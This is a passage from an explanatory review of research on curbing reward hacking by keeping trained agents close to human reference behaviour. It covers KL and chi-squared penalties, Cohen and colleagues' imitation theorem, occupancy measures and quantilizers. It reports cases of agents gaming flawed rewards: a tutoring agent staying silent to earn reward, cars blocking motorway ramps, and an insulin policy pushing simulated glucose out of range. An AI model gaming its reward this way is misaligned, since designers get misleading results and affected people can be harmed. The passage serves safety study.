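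How much an agent gains from such events depends on its reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a reward that equals what the designer wants plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence from it.

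For example, suppose people playing a game score more than t points in one out of every t³ matches, and an agent sometimes aims for an extreme score.

| Score the agent exceeds | How often people exceed it | How often the agent exceeds it | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 match in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 match in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats |

Both policies raise the agent's average score by at least about 10 points, but the more extreme one diverges from human behaviour about 500 times less. If the chance of scoring above t fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, each policy would diverge by about 10 nats. If the extreme scores came from a bug in the scoring, the agent would get them without playing better.

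Kwa and colleagues also prove that when the error has light tails and is independent of the designer's goal, loosening the penalty lets the agent achieve more of that goal, without limit if the goal has no upper bound. They concede that the error probably isn't independent in practice. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses similar findings, in which strong optimization stays useful if the true goal has heavier tails than the error.

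To see which case applies to current systems, Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score text for training language models. The scores looked light-tailed. A search for inputs with unusually high scores also found little to exploit. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

A match result is a safer reward still, because its value is capped at a win and a bounded reward rules out this failure. The failure the theorem describes is a greater risk for agents rewarded for points or kills without limit.

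### Unfamiliar situations

The reference policy is usually a model trained to predict people, and an agent can be close to the model without being close to the people. Training penalizes a model heavily for ruling out something people do, but hardly at all for leaving a little probability on something they never do. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the model gives it a 1% chance, and the agent matches the model and presses it 1% of the time. The agent's divergence from the model is zero and the people's is only 0.01 nats, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

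Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can matter a great deal in unfamiliar situations. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that might be producing the human's actions. It gives more weight to shorter programs and less to those that predict the recordings badly. For each program that predicts people well, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on maximizes reward. Both programs fit any recording equally well, so the imitator has to give both some weight.

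If the switch takes 20 extra bits of code, the second program has at least a millionth of the first one's weight. Once the event occurs, an agent can maximize reward as the second program does for the rest of the episode, and its total divergence from the imitator will be about 14 nats, the natural logarithm of a million. The exact bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward and the agent's target level of reward. It does not depend on how long the episode lasts or directly on how many recordings the imitator has seen.

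More recordings help only by making simple events familiar, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A game-playing agent could also cause a new event itself, for example by putting a building where no recorded player has put one.

Researchers tested part of the argument by having the language model Mixtral continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to write the teacher's lines and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The original Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy. The agent had a fixed budget for the whole conversation.

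With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same, but less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, still rated the original Mixtral's teaching better than this agent's in 85% of comparisons.

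A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent probably diverged more from real people than from the model of them. Longer conversations with the same budget did not weaken the effect. Silent turns became more frequent with a budget of 20 nats.

The experiment supports the idea that an agent can take a one-time penalty to switch a model into a simple, inhuman pattern. It does not confirm the whole theorem, which also relies on reward-maximizing behaviour being simple to describe, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The theorem's ideal imitator also gives weight to a far wider range of hypotheses than any real network does, and the theorem proves only that a suitable policy exists, not that training will find it.

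As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one of those models is correct, an agent's divergence from the person can be no larger than its divergence from this imitator. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help.

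Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of such an imitator, and an agent in the middle of a StarCraft match can't stop to ask. Cohen and colleagues also warn that the remedy could limit how far an agent surpasses people, though that is an advantage for a designer who wants human limits.

### Comparing visited states instead of single actions

Small changes in an agent's actions can also lead it into states that people rarely reach. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a policy to give insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, using a reward that put too much weight on insulin's price. At each step, the policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

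Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits every combination of situation and action. They tested both kinds of penalty on tasks where the training reward was flawed but they could calculate the true reward. In the table, higher numbers are better, and the glucose and traffic figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Glucose | Pandemic restrictions | Traffic |
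|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| Trained without a penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

Every penalty prevented the worst failures. In the traffic task, for instance, the policy without a penalty raised average speeds by making its cars block the ramps onto a motorway, which human drivers rarely do. Penalties on occupancy did better than penalties on actions, especially for glucose, where the penalty on actions did not improve on the reference policy. These results use the best penalty size in each case, which a designer who could not see the true reward would have trouble finding.

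The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the ratio of the agent's visit frequency to the reference policy's, averaged over the agent's visits, minus 1. It grows much faster than KL divergence when the agent often does things that are rare under the reference policy. Making a one-in-1,000 event certain gives a KL divergence of 6.9 but a χ² of 999. In the invented scoring game, moving from the first policy to the second cuts the KL divergence almost to zero but raises χ² from about 100,000 to 100 million. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence can understate such differences even when it measures occupancy.

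Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the training reward and the true reward in the situations that the reference policy visits. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy:

true gain ≥ (training gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

If r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a training gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but with a training gain of 0.5 the bound is negative, so it doesn't rule out a true loss. The theorem also assumes that the agent does only things the reference policy sometimes does. The paper shows that almost no penalty that compares only actions can provide a similar guarantee.

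The penalty on actions averages the divergence over steps, and the glucose policy kept that average low by departing only slightly from the reference policy at every step. A tight limit on the total divergence over an episode would restrain that policy too, because that total is never smaller than the divergence between the situations the two policies reach at any moment.

A whole-episode budget can also catch differences that a comparison of visited situations misses. Suppose half of all players attack early and half attack late, but nobody does both. An agent that does both in half its matches and neither in the rest attacks early and late as often as people do. Its occupancy measure may therefore match theirs exactly, unless the description of each situation includes what happened earlier. Separate caps also allow combinations that no person produces.

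Occupancy measures are also hard to calculate. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the difference by training a network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, so their penalty depends on a network that may miss some differences.

### Replies from 2026

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee weak in the worst case. They train an agent to do well under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the training reward, and report better worst-case results in five environments. Their method still depends on which situations the reference policy visits. In situations it never visits, the assumed correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be.

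Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, object that staying close to a reference policy can prevent real improvements as well as exploits. Their agent has no reference policy. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent predicts how it would behave after learning from it and after ignoring it. The agent discards the experience if, by its current estimate, learning from it would reduce its future reward. In seven environments, the agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

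That method needs some initial data without exploits, and it protects only what the agent already values. An agent that values winning would presumably accept an inhuman trick that helps it win. The method is therefore better suited to dealing with a flawed objective than to producing human-like play.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to combine human behaviour with optimization while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the proposal, which Taylor calls a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the actions people might take by how well they serve its goal. It then picks one at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to how often people take each action, instead of choosing the best one.

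If people take an action with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. For any cost C that is never negative, it follows that:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of human behaviour) / q

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. Suppose q = 0.1 and each "action" is a plan for a whole match. If people exploit some bug in one match in 500, the quantilizer exploits it in at most one in 50. The rate is that high only if every plan that uses the bug ranks in the best tenth.

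The bound is stricter than a KL budget because it applies to each action separately. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 has a KL divergence of about 6.9 nats from human behaviour. If people do something in one match in a billion, the quantilizer would do it in at most one match in a million. A KL budget of 6.9 nats would allow it in more than a third of matches.

The bound limits costs only relative to people's, so a cost that is already high for people can become ten times higher. It also doesn't keep the agent's results at human level, since a player who always performs as people do in their best tenth of matches will beat most of them. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, the factor of ten applies at every step, and after 1,000 steps the bound is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times the human cost. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that much depends on the choice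 of the human distribution.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when a quantilizer's guarantee is worth having. It divides what the designer wants into an explicit reward and a hidden part that people's demonstrations respect on average. If the hidden part can make an outcome much worse but not much better, a quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy. If the hidden part can make an outcome much better but only slightly worse, either copying people or simply optimizing has a better guarantee. If it can do both without limit, only copying people has any guarantee.

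Carey then trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simple games. Two had flawed rewards, and in the third, a pinball game, players could score with an unwanted trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three games. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two, and in the other game only the strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) did substantially better. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, which was not the game where quantilizers did best.

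*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports moderate optimization with a formal model. In the model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfectly specified reward does worse than one that doesn't optimize at all, but an agent that stays softly tied to its starting behaviour can do better than both.

### Whose behaviour is the reference?

All these methods measure an agent against its reference policy, so the reference policy's behaviour matters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that staying close to the reference policy limits how much an agent's rate of exploits can change, but keeps the rate low only if it was low in the reference policy. For this reason, the engines among Lichess's top-rated accounts would be a problem if the reference policy were trained on their games.

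*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves a related result about language models. When several answers earn the same reward, an ideal optimizer with a KL penalty keeps them in the same proportions as in the reference policy. For example, if people use a trick in 1% of their wins and it wins no more reliably than other methods, the agent will also use it in 1% of its wins. But if the trick works even slightly better, a weak enough penalty lets the agent use it almost every time.

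The designer also has to decide which people the reference policy should represent. A model of one person might suit a player who wants to practise against a particular rival. But there are few recordings of any one person, so more situations will be unlike the model's training data, and Cohen and colleagues expect closeness to fail in such situations.

A model of all players has more data and allows more varied play, including the very best. If the reference policy picks one of a ladder's 90,000 players at random before each match and plays as that person throughout, an agent that always plays as the champion diverges from it by at most ln 90,000, or 11.4 nats, per match. Any divergence budget larger than that lets the agent play at the champion's level every time.

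If the model instead averages everyone's choices separately at each move, the agent can combine one player's timing with another's aim with little or no penalty. Averaging can also cancel out individual mistakes, as it seems to in the weakest Maia models.

Designers who want a strong agent have reason to use only the best players as the reference. A weak reference policy limits how well the agent can do, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), and loosening the penalty to compensate lets the agent exploit flaws in its reward again. But an agent that plays much like champions would still be far better than a beginner. "Within human limits" could mean the limits of the opponent, of a typical player or of the best player, and designers can't use a measure of divergence to decide which to choose.

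Recordings also reflect the equipment people used. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) notes that the controls or a blocked view often limit people who demonstrate tasks by controlling a robot. In a game, reproducing such limits helps if the agent's opponents use the same equipment. But a reference policy trained on people with handheld controllers might give an agent clumsier aim than an opponent with a mouse has. Human play also changes over time. If people adopt a strategy they learned from an agent, it will still count as inhuman under a reference policy trained on older recordings.
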